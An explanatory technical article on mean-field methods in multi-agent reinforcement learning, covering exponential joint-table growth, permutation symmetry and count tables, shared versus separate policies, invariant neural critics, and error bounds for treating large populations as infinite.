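# Mean-field approximations in multi-agent reinforcement learning

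## Why joint policies grow exponentially with the number of agents

Mean-field approximations in multi-agent reinforcement learning are methods for training many interacting decision-makers without tracking each one separately. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or machine) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the multi-agent version, several agents learn in an environment they all affect, as cars do in a traffic network or traders in an energy market. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) describes how a model of every agent soon becomes too large to compute with, while a model of only one misses the feedback between individual decisions and collective behaviour. Mean-field methods keep that feedback but replace the other agents with a population distribution, which is the share of them in each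 state or taking each action.

### One agent

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ from a set $S$, takes an action $a$ from a set $A$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state. The agent aims for a large sum of discounted future rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

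The Q-function of a policy gives the expected discounted future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following that policy afterwards. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The optimal value of an action, $Q^*$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state. An agent that has $Q^*$ needs no further planning, since it can take the highest-valued action in its current state.

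In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through an example with a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, with no further rewards after that, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. If $x$ is the value of stepping right from the middle cell, then $x = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9\,x$, so $x \approx 0.976$. Stepping left from the middle cell is worth about 0.79, so the agent should go right.

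The unknown $x$ appears on both sides of its equation. In larger problems, repeating the Bellman update handles this. Each round puts the current guess at the Q-function into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess, and the first guess can be anything. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds are enough to cut the error a hundredfold.

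Those rounds require knowledge of $P$ and $r$. The algorithm known as Q-learning does without it. After each observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ it nudges one entry of the table,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. The table converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable pace. One transition improves one entry, and that becomes a serious matter once the table is large.

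### N agents

Suppose now that there are $N$ agents, each with its own state in $S$ and its own action in $A$. The state of the whole system is a list of $N$ states, and a joint action is a list of $N$ actions. A joint policy says what every agent does, given the states of all agents. If the agents share one reward and a central controller issues the joint action, no new theory is necessary: as Garrido-Merchán points out, this is an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions happen to have $N$ components. What changes is the size. There are $|S|^N$ joint states and $|A|^N$ joint actions, so the full Q-table has

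$$(|S||A|)^N = d^N$$

entries, where $d = |S||A|$ is the number of state-action pairs per agent.

Take a fleet of warehouse robots, each in one of four zones and each with five possible actions, so that $d = 20$.

| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | Entries in the joint Q-table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 400 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 9,765,625 | about 10 trillion |
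| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 95 trillion | about 10²⁶ |

Each additional robot multiplies the last column by 20. A joint policy that randomises freely needs a probability for each entry in the Q-table, so it is just as large. The Q-table can also grow exponentially when the state is not a list of individual states. Carmona and Laurière consider an environment whose number of states does not grow with $N$, and the table still grows as $|A|^N$.

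### Storage, computation and samples

The table creates three problems that are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may do little for the others.

Storage is the most visible problem. At four bytes per entry, the ten-robot table takes up about 41 terabytes. A neural network that estimates $Q$ from the joint state and action needs no table, and its input grows only in proportion to $N$. Carmona and Laurière acknowledge this but add that exploring joint actions and learning coordinated behaviour can still require substantial data and computation.

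Computation is a separate expense, which remains even when the dynamics are fully known. A plain Bellman update for ten robots visits 10 trillion entries and for each one sums over a million possible next joint states, which makes about $10^{19}$ multiplications per round. Merely picking the best joint action in one state means comparing 9,765,625 candidates, unless the Q-function has some structure to exploit. The usual statement that Markov decision processes are solvable in polynomial time is true here and of little comfort, because the polynomial is in the size of the table. (Simulating the fleet is cheap by comparison. Carmona and Laurière put it at order $N^2$ operations per step if every pair of agents interacts, and order $N$ if agents interact only through a few averages.)

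Agents also need samples, the observed transitions from which they learn. A fleet that makes one joint move per second would need more than 300,000 years to visit each entry of the ten-robot table once. Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to learn a policy of a stated quality. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *V-Learning* that for most earlier algorithms this number was at least proportional to the number of joint actions. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) explains that the dynamics and the Q-functions both have exponentially many parameters, so an algorithm that estimates either one directly typically needs exponentially many samples.

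Compressing the Q-table does not reliably reduce the number of samples needed. According to *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024), approximating a very large state space with a parametric function, the usual remedy for one agent, tends to bring back the exponential dependence on $N$. Methods that train a policy directly, without a Q-table, can also have this problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a result by Lowe and colleagues for agents that each choose between two actions with equal probability. The chance that a gradient estimated from a single sample points in a direction that improves the policies falls exponentially with the number of agents.

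### Letting each agent learn alone

One way to avoid the joint table is to give each agent its own table and treat the other agents as part of its environment. Each agent then chooses among $|A|$ actions instead of $|A|^N$ joint actions. If each agent also uses only its own state, ten robots need ten tables of 20 entries, or 200 entries in total.

The approach is exact as long as the others stand still. Write $\mathbf{s}$ for the joint state, $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$, and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. If the other policies are fixed and agent $i$ sees the joint state, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities

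$$P_i(\mathbf{s}' \mid \mathbf{s}, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid \mathbf{s})\Big)\, P(\mathbf{s}' \mid \mathbf{s}, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Agent $i$ treats the other agents' policies as part of its environment, so $P_i$ changes when they learn. The Bellman equation that agent $i$ is trying to solve then changes too, and the convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies. This problem is called non-stationarity.

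Garrido-Merchán analyses a small game that shows how much reward can be lost. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the number in the payoff table's cell for their pair of actions.

| | Second agent: 0 | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **First agent: 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **First agent: 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

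A central controller immediately picks the cell worth 10. Independent learners begin by exploring, and the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 against a partner who acts at random. Each agent therefore learns to prefer action 2, and the pair settles on a reward of 4. If the partner had already settled on action 0, action 0 would earn 10 instead of −3.33, even though the rules of the game are the same. Researchers have tried optimistic starting values, learning rates that raise estimates faster than they lower them, and rules that discard some of the worst outcomes. These methods all steer the pair towards the better cell, but none has a proof of convergence.

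Agents with opposed interests may never converge. In rock-paper-scissors, under an idealised continuous-time learning rule, the players' mixture of actions circles the equilibrium forever. The average reward stays at zero, so a plot of reward against training time is flat, as it would be if the policies had converged. Researchers therefore measure exploitability instead, which is how much one agent could gain by deviating while all others keep to their policies. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

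Independent learning can still work. Jin and colleagues build on algorithms designed for rewards that an adversary may change at will, which already account for moving targets. Each agent keeps a value for each state of the system instead of a Q-value for each joint action. Learning takes on the order of $H^5 \times (\text{system states}) \times |A| / \epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. For ten agents with five actions each, the action factor falls from 9,765,625 to 5.

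With many agents and arbitrary rewards, the guarantee covers only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. The agents coordinate through a shared random signal, and none of them can gain by committing in advance to a policy that ignores it. More important for large populations, the bound still contains a factor equal to the number of system states, which is $|S|^N$ for the robots. A lower bound that Jin and colleagues cite is also proportional to this number, so no algorithm can remove the factor in general. Removing it requires an assumption about the system itself, such as the mean-field assumption that the agents are interchangeable.

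### Training with central information

Much applied work combines centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic (a learned estimate of the Q-function) takes the states and actions of all agents as input. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

This partly fixes the moving-target problem. Given the whole joint action, the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next joint state are the same whatever policies the agents follow, so a change in an agent's policy does not by itself make the critic's data misleading. But the learning problem is now much larger, because the critic's input ranges over $d^N$ combinations. Carmona and Laurière conclude that the approach does not always resolve the scaling problem, since its algorithms still depend on joint actions and the global state.

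To shrink the critic, the designer must restrict what it can represent. One popular restriction writes the joint value as a sum with one term per agent, so each agent can find its part of the best joint action simply by maximising its own term. The penalty game above does not fit this form. In any table built from such sums, the two diagonal cells would have the same total as the two off-diagonal cells, but here 10 and 6 add up to 16, while the two cells of −20 add up to −40. Whether this kind of restriction is harmless depends on the task, and the same question arises for the mean-field restriction.

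When agents act on private observations, the problem is hard even when $N$ is small. Garrido-Merchán notes that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for finding the best decentralised policy over a finite horizon, even with two agents and a fully known model.

### One planner or many interested parties

Agents are interchangeable, or homogeneous, when they have the same states, actions, dynamics and rewards. We then only need to know how many agents are in each state, and for fixed $d$ the number of possible counts grows only polynomially with $N$. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the counts become a distribution $\mu$, called the mean field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the limiting problem as one with a single representative agent whose environment includes the population distribution.

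There are two such problems, and confusing them leads to wrong answers. Let $J(\pi, \mu)$ be the expected discounted reward of one agent that follows policy $\pi$ while the population evolves along the path $\mu$. Let $\mu^{\pi}$ be the population's path when every agent follows $\pi$.

Mean-field control is the cooperative problem. A planner chooses one policy for the whole population to maximise its average reward:

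$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, \mu^{\pi}).$$

A mean-field game is the non-cooperative problem. Each agent responds optimally to a population that it is too small to influence, and the population's behaviour consists of those same responses. A solution is a pair $(\pi^*, \mu^*)$ with

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \mu^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu^* = \mu^{\pi^*}.$$

The planner takes into account that a new policy moves the crowd, whereas an agent in the game takes the crowd as given.

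Garrido-Merchán recasts a classic traffic example in these terms. Drivers choose between a narrow road, where each driver's cost is $m$, the fraction of drivers who use it, and a wide road, where the cost is always 1. The narrow road has the lower cost whenever $m$ is below 1, so in the game everybody takes it and each driver's cost is 1. A planner minimises the average cost $m \cdot m + (1-m) \cdot 1$, which reaches its minimum of 0.75 at $m = 1/2$. The average cost of selfish driving is therefore a third higher than that of planned driving. This gap remains even with an infinite population, so an algorithm that reliably finds the equilibrium of a mean-field game may still leave the average cost well above what a planner could achieve.

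### From particles to learning agents

The mean-field idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Physicists studying large systems of identical particles with symmetric interactions replaced the influence of every particle on every other with a single average field. In 1988, the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal published a related model in their work on anonymous sequential games. Mean-field games in the modern sense date from 2006 and 2007, when Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed them in control engineering and Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed them independently in mathematics.

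In continuous time, the theory typically couples two equations. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the counterpart of the Bellman equation, runs backwards from the end of the period and gives one agent's best behaviour given the crowd. The Fokker–Planck equation runs forwards and describes how the crowd moves given that behaviour. With finitely many states and discrete time steps, they become an ordinary Bellman equation and a rule for updating a histogram of the crowd's states.

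Solving such equations requires a known model. Reinforcement learning replaces the model with sampled experience, and it has been combined with mean-field theory in more than one way. According to *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026), Yang and colleagues proposed in 2018 replacing the joint action in each agent's Q-function with the mean action, the share of its neighbours taking each action. The cooperative branch, the subject of Carmona and Laurière's book, returns to a single Markov decision process with a central controller. The state of this process is now the population distribution, and the controller's action specifies how the agents in each state divide themselves among the available actions.

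## Exact symmetry: replacing names with counts

If two warehouse robots of the same model trade places and jobs, the warehouse runs as before, but the joint Q-table has separate entries for the two situations. With ten robots at ten different state-action pairs, 10! = 3,628,800 entries describe the same situation with the robots' names rearranged, and a learner that treats these entries as unrelated must estimate each one separately. If the agents are interchangeable, merging the entries loses nothing, for any number of agents.

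To state the condition precisely, let $\kappa$ be a relabelling of the agents. It reorders the list of states and the list of actions in the same way, so each agent's action travels with its state. The agents are interchangeable if, for every $\kappa$,

$$r(\kappa\mathbf{s}, \kappa\mathbf{a}) = r(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\kappa\mathbf{s}' \mid \kappa\mathbf{s}, \kappa\mathbf{a}) = P(\mathbf{s}' \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}),$$

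where $r$ is the team's shared reward. A function whose value stays the same under every relabelling is permutation invariant.

### From a symmetric reward to a symmetric Q-function

The proof follows the Bellman update round by round. Start with the guess $Q_0 = 0$, which is trivially permutation invariant. Suppose that after $k$ rounds the guess $Q_k$ is still invariant. The next guess, at a relabelled state and action, is

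$$Q_{k+1}(\kappa\mathbf{s}, \kappa\mathbf{a}) = r(\kappa\mathbf{s}, \kappa\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{\mathbf{s}'} P(\mathbf{s}' \mid \kappa\mathbf{s}, \kappa\mathbf{a}) \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_k(\mathbf{s}', \mathbf{a}').$$

The sum runs over all joint states and the maximum over all joint actions. Going through either list in a different order changes nothing, so $\kappa\mathbf{s}'$ can stand in for $\mathbf{s}'$ and $\kappa\mathbf{a}'$ for $\mathbf{a}'$:

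$$Q_{k+1}(\kappa\mathbf{s}, \kappa\mathbf{a}) = r(\kappa\mathbf{s}, \kappa\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{\mathbf{s}'} P(\kappa\mathbf{s}' \mid \kappa\mathbf{s}, \kappa\mathbf{a}) \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_k(\kappa\mathbf{s}', \kappa\mathbf{a}').$$

We can now remove every $\kappa$ on the right, because the reward and the transition probabilities are invariant by assumption and $Q_k$ is invariant by the induction hypothesis. This leaves $Q_{k+1}(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a})$. Every guess $Q_k$ is therefore invariant, and so is the limit $Q^*$.

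*Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter proof of the same result. It shows that the relabelled $Q^*$ solves the same Bellman equation as $Q^*$, and since that equation has only one solution, the two must be equal. The induction, however, also covers every intermediate table. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) states the practical consequence that Q-learning on the population distribution performs the same updates as Q-learning on the joint table.

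Let $c(s,a)$ be the number of agents that are in state $s$ and take action $a$. These $d$ counts add up to $N$, and dividing them by $N$ gives the empirical distribution. $Q^*$ depends only on $c$, because two joint state-action pairs with the same counts differ only by a relabelling of the agents, which leaves $Q^*$ unchanged.

A central controller can also plan with the counts alone. Write $m'$ for the number of agents in each state at the next step. The probability of reaching $m'$ is a sum over all joint states with those numbers, and a relabelling merely shuffles the terms of the sum. The Bellman equation becomes

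$$Q^*(c) = r(c) + \gamma \sum_{m'} P(m' \mid c)\, \max_{c' \text{ consistent with } m'} Q^*(c'),$$

where $c'$ is consistent with $m'$ if it puts the right number of agents in each state. To act, the controller looks up the best counts and then hands out the actions within each state in any way that gives the right totals.

### How many count vectors there are

Picture $N$ dots in a row, with $d-1$ dividers placed among them. The dots before the first divider are the agents at the first state-action pair, the dots between the first and second dividers are the agents at the next pair, and so on. Every arrangement gives one count vector and every count vector has one arrangement, so their number is

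$$\binom{N+d-1}{d-1}.$$

With 100 agents that each have two states and two actions, $d = 4$. The joint table has $4^{100} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$ entries, while the count table has 176,851 and takes up about 700 kilobytes. For the warehouse fleet, with $d = 20$, the saving is just as large, but the remaining count table is much harder to store.

| Robots | Joint table, $d^N$ | Count table, exact | The bound $N^d$ |
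|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 210 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 42,504 | about 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | about 10¹³ | about 20 million | 10²⁰ |
| 20 | about 10²⁶ | about 69 billion | about 10²⁶ |
| 100 | about 10¹³⁰ | about 5 × 10²¹ | 10⁴⁰ |

Using counts makes the problem tractable for ten robots. At one joint move per second, visiting every table entry once would take 232 days instead of more than 300,000 years. Each Bellman update also takes less computation, because it sums over 286 possible next counts rather than a million joint states. The problem is still intractable for a hundred robots, because their table would take up about 20 zettabytes at four bytes per entry.

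The last column gives the bound $N^d$, which papers usually quote. Anand and colleagues describe mean-field methods as needing on the order of $N^d$ samples, up to a further factor of $d$. The bound comes from letting each of the $d$ counts take roughly $N$ values independently, although the counts must add up to $N$. When $N$ is much larger than $d^2$, the exact number is close to $N^{d-1}/(d-1)!$, so the bound is too large by a factor of about $N\,(d-1)!$. For 100 agents and $d = 4$, the bound is 100 million and the exact number is 176,851.

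This looseness matters when $N$ is smaller than $d$ or close to it. Merging entries cannot increase their number, so the exact count table is never larger than the joint table, but the bound can be. For ten robots, the bound is ten million times larger than the joint table. Anand and colleagues accordingly treat the joint table as the better choice whenever its size is below the bound.

No sharper counting removes the dependence on $d$, however. The table's size is polynomial in $N$, but the exponent is $d-1$. Going from 100 to 200 agents multiplies the table by about 8 when $d = 4$ and by about 220,000 when $d = 20$. Symmetry removes the exponential growth in the number of agents and leaves a cost that depends on how much each agent can be and do. (Basing the counts on a random sample of the agents attacks this remaining cost, but it gives up exactness.)

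### When every agent follows the same rule

A controller that works with counts can send three of the robots in a zone left and two right. A fixed rule that all robots share cannot, since robots in the same state take the same action, but its table is much smaller. The team's decision is now a single map from states to actions, and there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such maps, or 625 for the warehouse. There are $\binom{N+|S|-1}{|S|-1}$ possible counts of agents across the states. For 100 robots, the table therefore has 176,851 × 625, or about 111 million, entries, compared with 5 × 10²¹ for the controller that can split a group.

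*Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020) proves that when all agents use the same decision rule, planning can be done exactly with counts of agents in each state, even if nobody sees the joint state. Each agent observes its own state and the share of agents in each state, which a grid operator or a base station could broadcast. The proof introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only these shares and announces a map from states to actions at each step.

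The key lemma is that, given the shares, every assignment of names to states is equally likely. This holds at the start because the agents' initial states are drawn independently from one distribution. It continues to hold because all agents apply the same map and their random disturbances are independent and identically distributed. The history therefore gives the coordinator no information beyond the current shares, so it can plan with those alone. Even if the cost singles out particular agents, the coordinator can average it over the equally likely assignments. No separate coordinator is needed, because every agent sees the same shares and can solve the same planning problem, provided that all agents break ties in the same way.

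Arabneydi and Mahajan solve an example with 100 electrical devices, each in one of two states. Without intervention, about a third of the devices are in state 1 on average, and the operator aims to keep 70 percent there. For each state, the operator can leave the devices in it alone at no cost, or push them towards either state at a cost. A push works with probability 0.8 per device. There are 101 possible counts and nine possible maps from states to actions, so the table has 909 entries. The joint table would have $6^{100}$ entries, and the count table for a controller that could give different actions to devices in the same state would have about 97 million.

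Arabneydi and Mahajan point out that the restriction to shared fixed rules has a drawback. An operator who wants to push half of the devices in a state has to push all of them or none.

### Identical agents that must act differently

Interchangeable agents may need to act differently even when the Q-function is permutation invariant. The smallest example has two agents in the same state and two tasks. The team earns 1 if the agents pick different tasks and 0 if they pick the same one. Swapping the agents does not change the reward, so the Q-function is permutation invariant, and both ways of dividing the tasks have the value 1.

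- A controller that tells one agent to take task A and the other to take task B earns 1.
- If both agents follow the same random rule and pick task A with probability $p$, they earn $2p(1-p)$ on average, which is at most 1/2.
- If both follow the same fixed rule, they always collide and earn 0.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a single policy shared by both agents cannot learn the optimum in this game, while separate policies trained by gradient ascent can reach it. Symmetry guarantees only that the swapped assignment is equally good. One of the two assignments must still be chosen, and a shared policy gives the agents no way to choose.

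The same difficulty affects the step from an invariant Q-function to an invariant policy. Li and colleagues obtain the policy by taking the joint action with the highest value, but here two joint actions tie, and choosing either breaks the symmetry. Choosing between them with a fair coin restores it, since relabelling the agents then leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. Probability theorists call such a policy exchangeable. The agents' choices are still not independent, because each agent's task determines the other's.

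Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024) prove the general version for finite teams in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*. Under mild continuity conditions, an exchangeable optimal policy always exists, but it may need to correlate the agents' actions. Broadcasting a random signal to everyone does not provide the needed correlation if the agents all respond to it with the same rule. Given any signal, the two agents above still choose independently with some common probability $p$ and earn at most 1/2.

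Large groups can lose much less by choosing independently. If $N$ exchangeable agents each make a yes-or-no choice, the correlation between any two of them cannot be lower than $-1/(N-1)$. Two agents can therefore always choose opposite options, but with 100 agents the lowest possible correlation is about −0.01. In a large group, any two agents can avoid each other's choices only slightly more than they would by choosing independently. Whether the *reward* is also close to optimal depends on how it treats small errors, and the result differs greatly across three versions of the splitting problem.

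Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a coordination game to warn against shared policies. An even number $N$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the list chooses 0 and the second half chooses 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The best shared policy achieves only $2/2^N$ of the optimum. This result is correct, but when there are more than two agents, they are not interchangeable. Swapping the actions of one agent from each half turns a winning joint action into a losing one, so the reward depends on the agents' names.

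A symmetric version gives a reward of 1 for *any* exact even split. The best shared random rule is for each agent to flip a fair coin, which succeeds with probability $\binom{N}{N/2}/2^N$, or roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$. A graded version instead gives a reward of 1 minus the gap between the two tasks' shares of the agents. Under fair coins, the expected gap is also $\binom{N}{N/2}/2^N$, so the expected reward is 1 minus this quantity.

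| Agents | Only two named splits pay | Any exact even split pays | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.008 | 0.992 |

The entries are expected rewards under the best shared random rule. A coordinated team would earn 1 in every cell. With the graded reward, the loss from shared randomisation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. With the all-or-nothing reward, the loss grows towards 1, even though the agents are just as interchangeable and their split is just as close to even. The reward must therefore also change gradually with the population distribution, a condition that was not part of the symmetry argument. Sanjari and colleagues assume this kind of continuity when they prove that identical independent policies are nearly optimal in large teams.

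A large group does not help if the number of tasks grows with it. In an example from Arabneydi and Mahajan, $N$ agents must occupy $N$ different positions. If each agent picks a position uniformly at random, they succeed with probability $N!/N^N$, which is below 0.04 percent for ten agents.

In some problems, identical behaviour is optimal for any number of agents. *Team-Optimal Solution of Finite Number of Mean-Field Coupled LQG Subsystems* (2020) treats agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and finds that the optimal rule is unique, the same for all agents, and linear in the agent's own state and the population average. A unique optimum must be symmetric here, because if two agents needed different rules, swapping the rules would give a second optimum. The task game, by contrast, has two optima, and there is no intermediate task for agents to choose.

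Shared policies also do well in practice. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares a shared network with separate networks on ten maps of the combat game StarCraft, and the shared network had the higher median win rate on all ten. On a map that pits six units against eight, it won 88 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for separate networks. This is likely because a shared network learns from every unit's experience and can still give units different actions when they observe different things from different positions. The 1/2 bound applies only to agents that a shared rule cannot tell apart.

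### Building the symmetry into a neural network

A count table needs a finite list of states. Robots with continuous positions have no such list, and even when the list is finite, the table may be too large. A neural network can have the same invariance to input order built in, so it does not have to learn it from data.

The simplest design is called Deep Sets. Li and colleagues use it for the critic, which takes the form

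$$F(s, \mathbf{s}, a) = h\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \phi(s, s_j, a)\right).$$

A small network $\phi$ turns each agent's state into a vector, called an embedding. The embeddings are averaged, and a second network $h$ turns the average into a value. The average does not depend on the order of the agents, so the output is permutation invariant whatever the weights are. The count vector is a special case. If $\phi$ outputs a 1 in the position of the agent's state-action pair and 0 elsewhere, the average is the empirical distribution. A trained $\phi$ can keep less information than that, or more useful information when states are continuous. Since all agents share $\phi$, the number of weights does not depend on $N$, and the same network can handle a fleet that grows or shrinks.

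*PIC* (2019) achieves the same invariance with a graph convolutional network, in which each layer updates every agent's embedding using its neighbours' embeddings. Its graph connects every agent to every other, so no agent has a special position. Li and colleagues note that the invariance can fail on other graphs, where it matters who is connected to whom.

Li and colleagues prove that their training algorithm converges to the best policy of the limiting problem with infinitely many agents. After $K$ rounds of policy improvement, the best policy found so far falls short of the optimum by order $1/\sqrt{K}$. The theorem requires very wide two-layer networks that can represent the Q-function of every policy the algorithm might produce. It also requires the number of agents to grow at least like $K^3$, because the algorithm uses the agents' states as random samples of the population distribution.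 Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many rounds and 64 times as many agents. Li and colleagues call a large population a blessing for this reason, but the theorem is of little use for a team of ten.

The experiments use between 3 and 200 simulated agents. In one task the agents must spread out to cover landmarks, with one landmark per agent, and in another they push a ball to a target together. In the landmark task with 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents, the critic with averaged embeddings learned faster or reached a higher reward than an ordinary network, a graph convolutional critic and a version of the 2018 mean-action method. Covering landmarks requires agents to divide the task, which they can still do under a shared policy because they observe different positions and can therefore be sent to different places.

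These results are good evidence that the invariant design uses its weights efficiently, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiments combine the invariant critic with an ordinary policy network and use a different training algorithm from 15 agents upwards. The comparison also keeps the number of critic weights roughly equal. Because an ordinary network needs separate input weights for each agent, its hidden layers could have only 7 units at 200 agents, compared with 187 in the invariant critic. The comparison therefore doesn't show how an ordinary network of normal width would have performed.

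### The assumption behind the proof

Every exact result in this argument assumes the two equations for $r$ and $P$, but mathematics cannot establish that a real fleet satisfies them. Robots of the same model differ in battery wear and wheel grip, and drivers differ in patience. An experimenter can test the assumption by swapping two agents and comparing the outcomes. A clear difference refutes it, but a few swaps that show no difference do not prove that it holds for all states and all pairs.

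The state can record some differences between agents. If each robot carries a parcel for one of 50 bays, the robots are interchangeable only when the state includes the destination. The four zones then become 200 states, and $d$ rises from 20 to 1,000. Designers can record several types of agent in the same way, which also increases $d$. In the extreme case where every agent is its own type, the counts identify each agent individually, so using them no longer makes the problem smaller.

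A designer who wrongly assumes that agents are interchangeable may not notice the mistake. Suppose that one of two robots is slow and the controller must decide which of them takes the long route. The two assignments have different values, but a permutation-invariant critic that receives only positions and actions must assign both the same value. Training produces an estimate between the two true values, and the remaining error looks like ordinary noise in the rewards.

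## Approximation theorems: treating a large population as infinite

For a hundred warehouse robots, the exact table of counts still has about 5 × 10²¹ entries. Treating the fleet as infinite removes $N$ from the problem. Counts become proportions, and the randomness in individual robots' behavior averages out. A policy computed for the infinite fleet is not exactly optimal for a hundred robots, so we need to know how much reward it loses.

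Besides being interchangeable, the agents must meet two conditions for the argument to work. An agent's reward $r(s,a,\mu)$ and its next-state probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a,\mu)$ may depend on the other agents only through the population distribution $\mu$. The agents must also move independently of each other, given their current states and actions. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2023), in *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where independence fails. Suppose a ride-hailing vehicle's state consists of the locations of nearby riders. If the pickup areas of two vehicles overlap, one new rider changes both states at once, so the vehicles do not move independently even if they are interchangeable.

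### The limiting decision process

In the limit, a planner controls the distribution itself. The state of the decision process is $\mu$, and the action is a rule $h$ that gives the probability $h(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ for an agent in state $s$. The next distribution is

$$\Phi(\mu,h)(s') = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} \mu(s)\,h(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\mu),$$

and the planner's reward is the population average, $\bar r(\mu,h) = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s)\,h(a \mid s)\,r(s,a,\mu)$. The optimal value again satisfies a Bellman equation:

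$$V(\mu) = \max_h \big[\, \bar r(\mu,h) + \gamma\, V(\Phi(\mu,h)) \,\big].$$

Unlike Arabneydi and Mahajan's grid operator, this planner can use random rules, so it can push half of the devices in a state by having each one flip a coin. In an infinite population, exactly half are pushed. With 100 devices in the state, the number pushed typically differs from 50 by about five, and the approximation theorems have to bound the effect of these differences.

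Because $\Phi$ is deterministic, a planner who knows the starting distribution can compute the population's whole path in advance. Each agent then needs only its own state and the current time to choose its actions.

The limiting problem no longer depends on $N$, but it still depends on $|S|$. The distribution $\mu$ varies continuously, and even if a planner rounds every share to a multiple of 10 percent, there are about 131 million possible distributions over 25 states. Learning algorithms for the limiting problem have to deal with this difficulty, whereas the approximation theorems take a good solution as given.

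### How the error builds up

Measure the gap between two distributions by their total absolute difference, $\|\mu - \mu'\|_1 = \sum_s |\mu(s) - \mu'(s)|$, which lies between 0 and 2. Suppose that $N$ agents draw their next states independently and that agent $i$ lands in $s'$ with probability $p_i(s')$. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the $p_i$ and $\hat p$ the distribution that the agents actually produce. The share $\hat p(s')$ has mean $\bar p(s')$ and variance

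$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^N p_i(s')\big(1-p_i(s')\big) \;\le\; \frac{\bar p(s')}{N}.$$

An average absolute error is never larger than the standard deviation, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat p - \bar p\|_1 \;\le\; \sum_{s'} \sqrt{\frac{\bar p(s')}{N}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which shows that the sum of square roots is largest when all states are equally likely. With 25 states and 100 agents, the bound is 0.5. The exact average for a uniform distribution is about 0.38, so the bound is fairly tight here.

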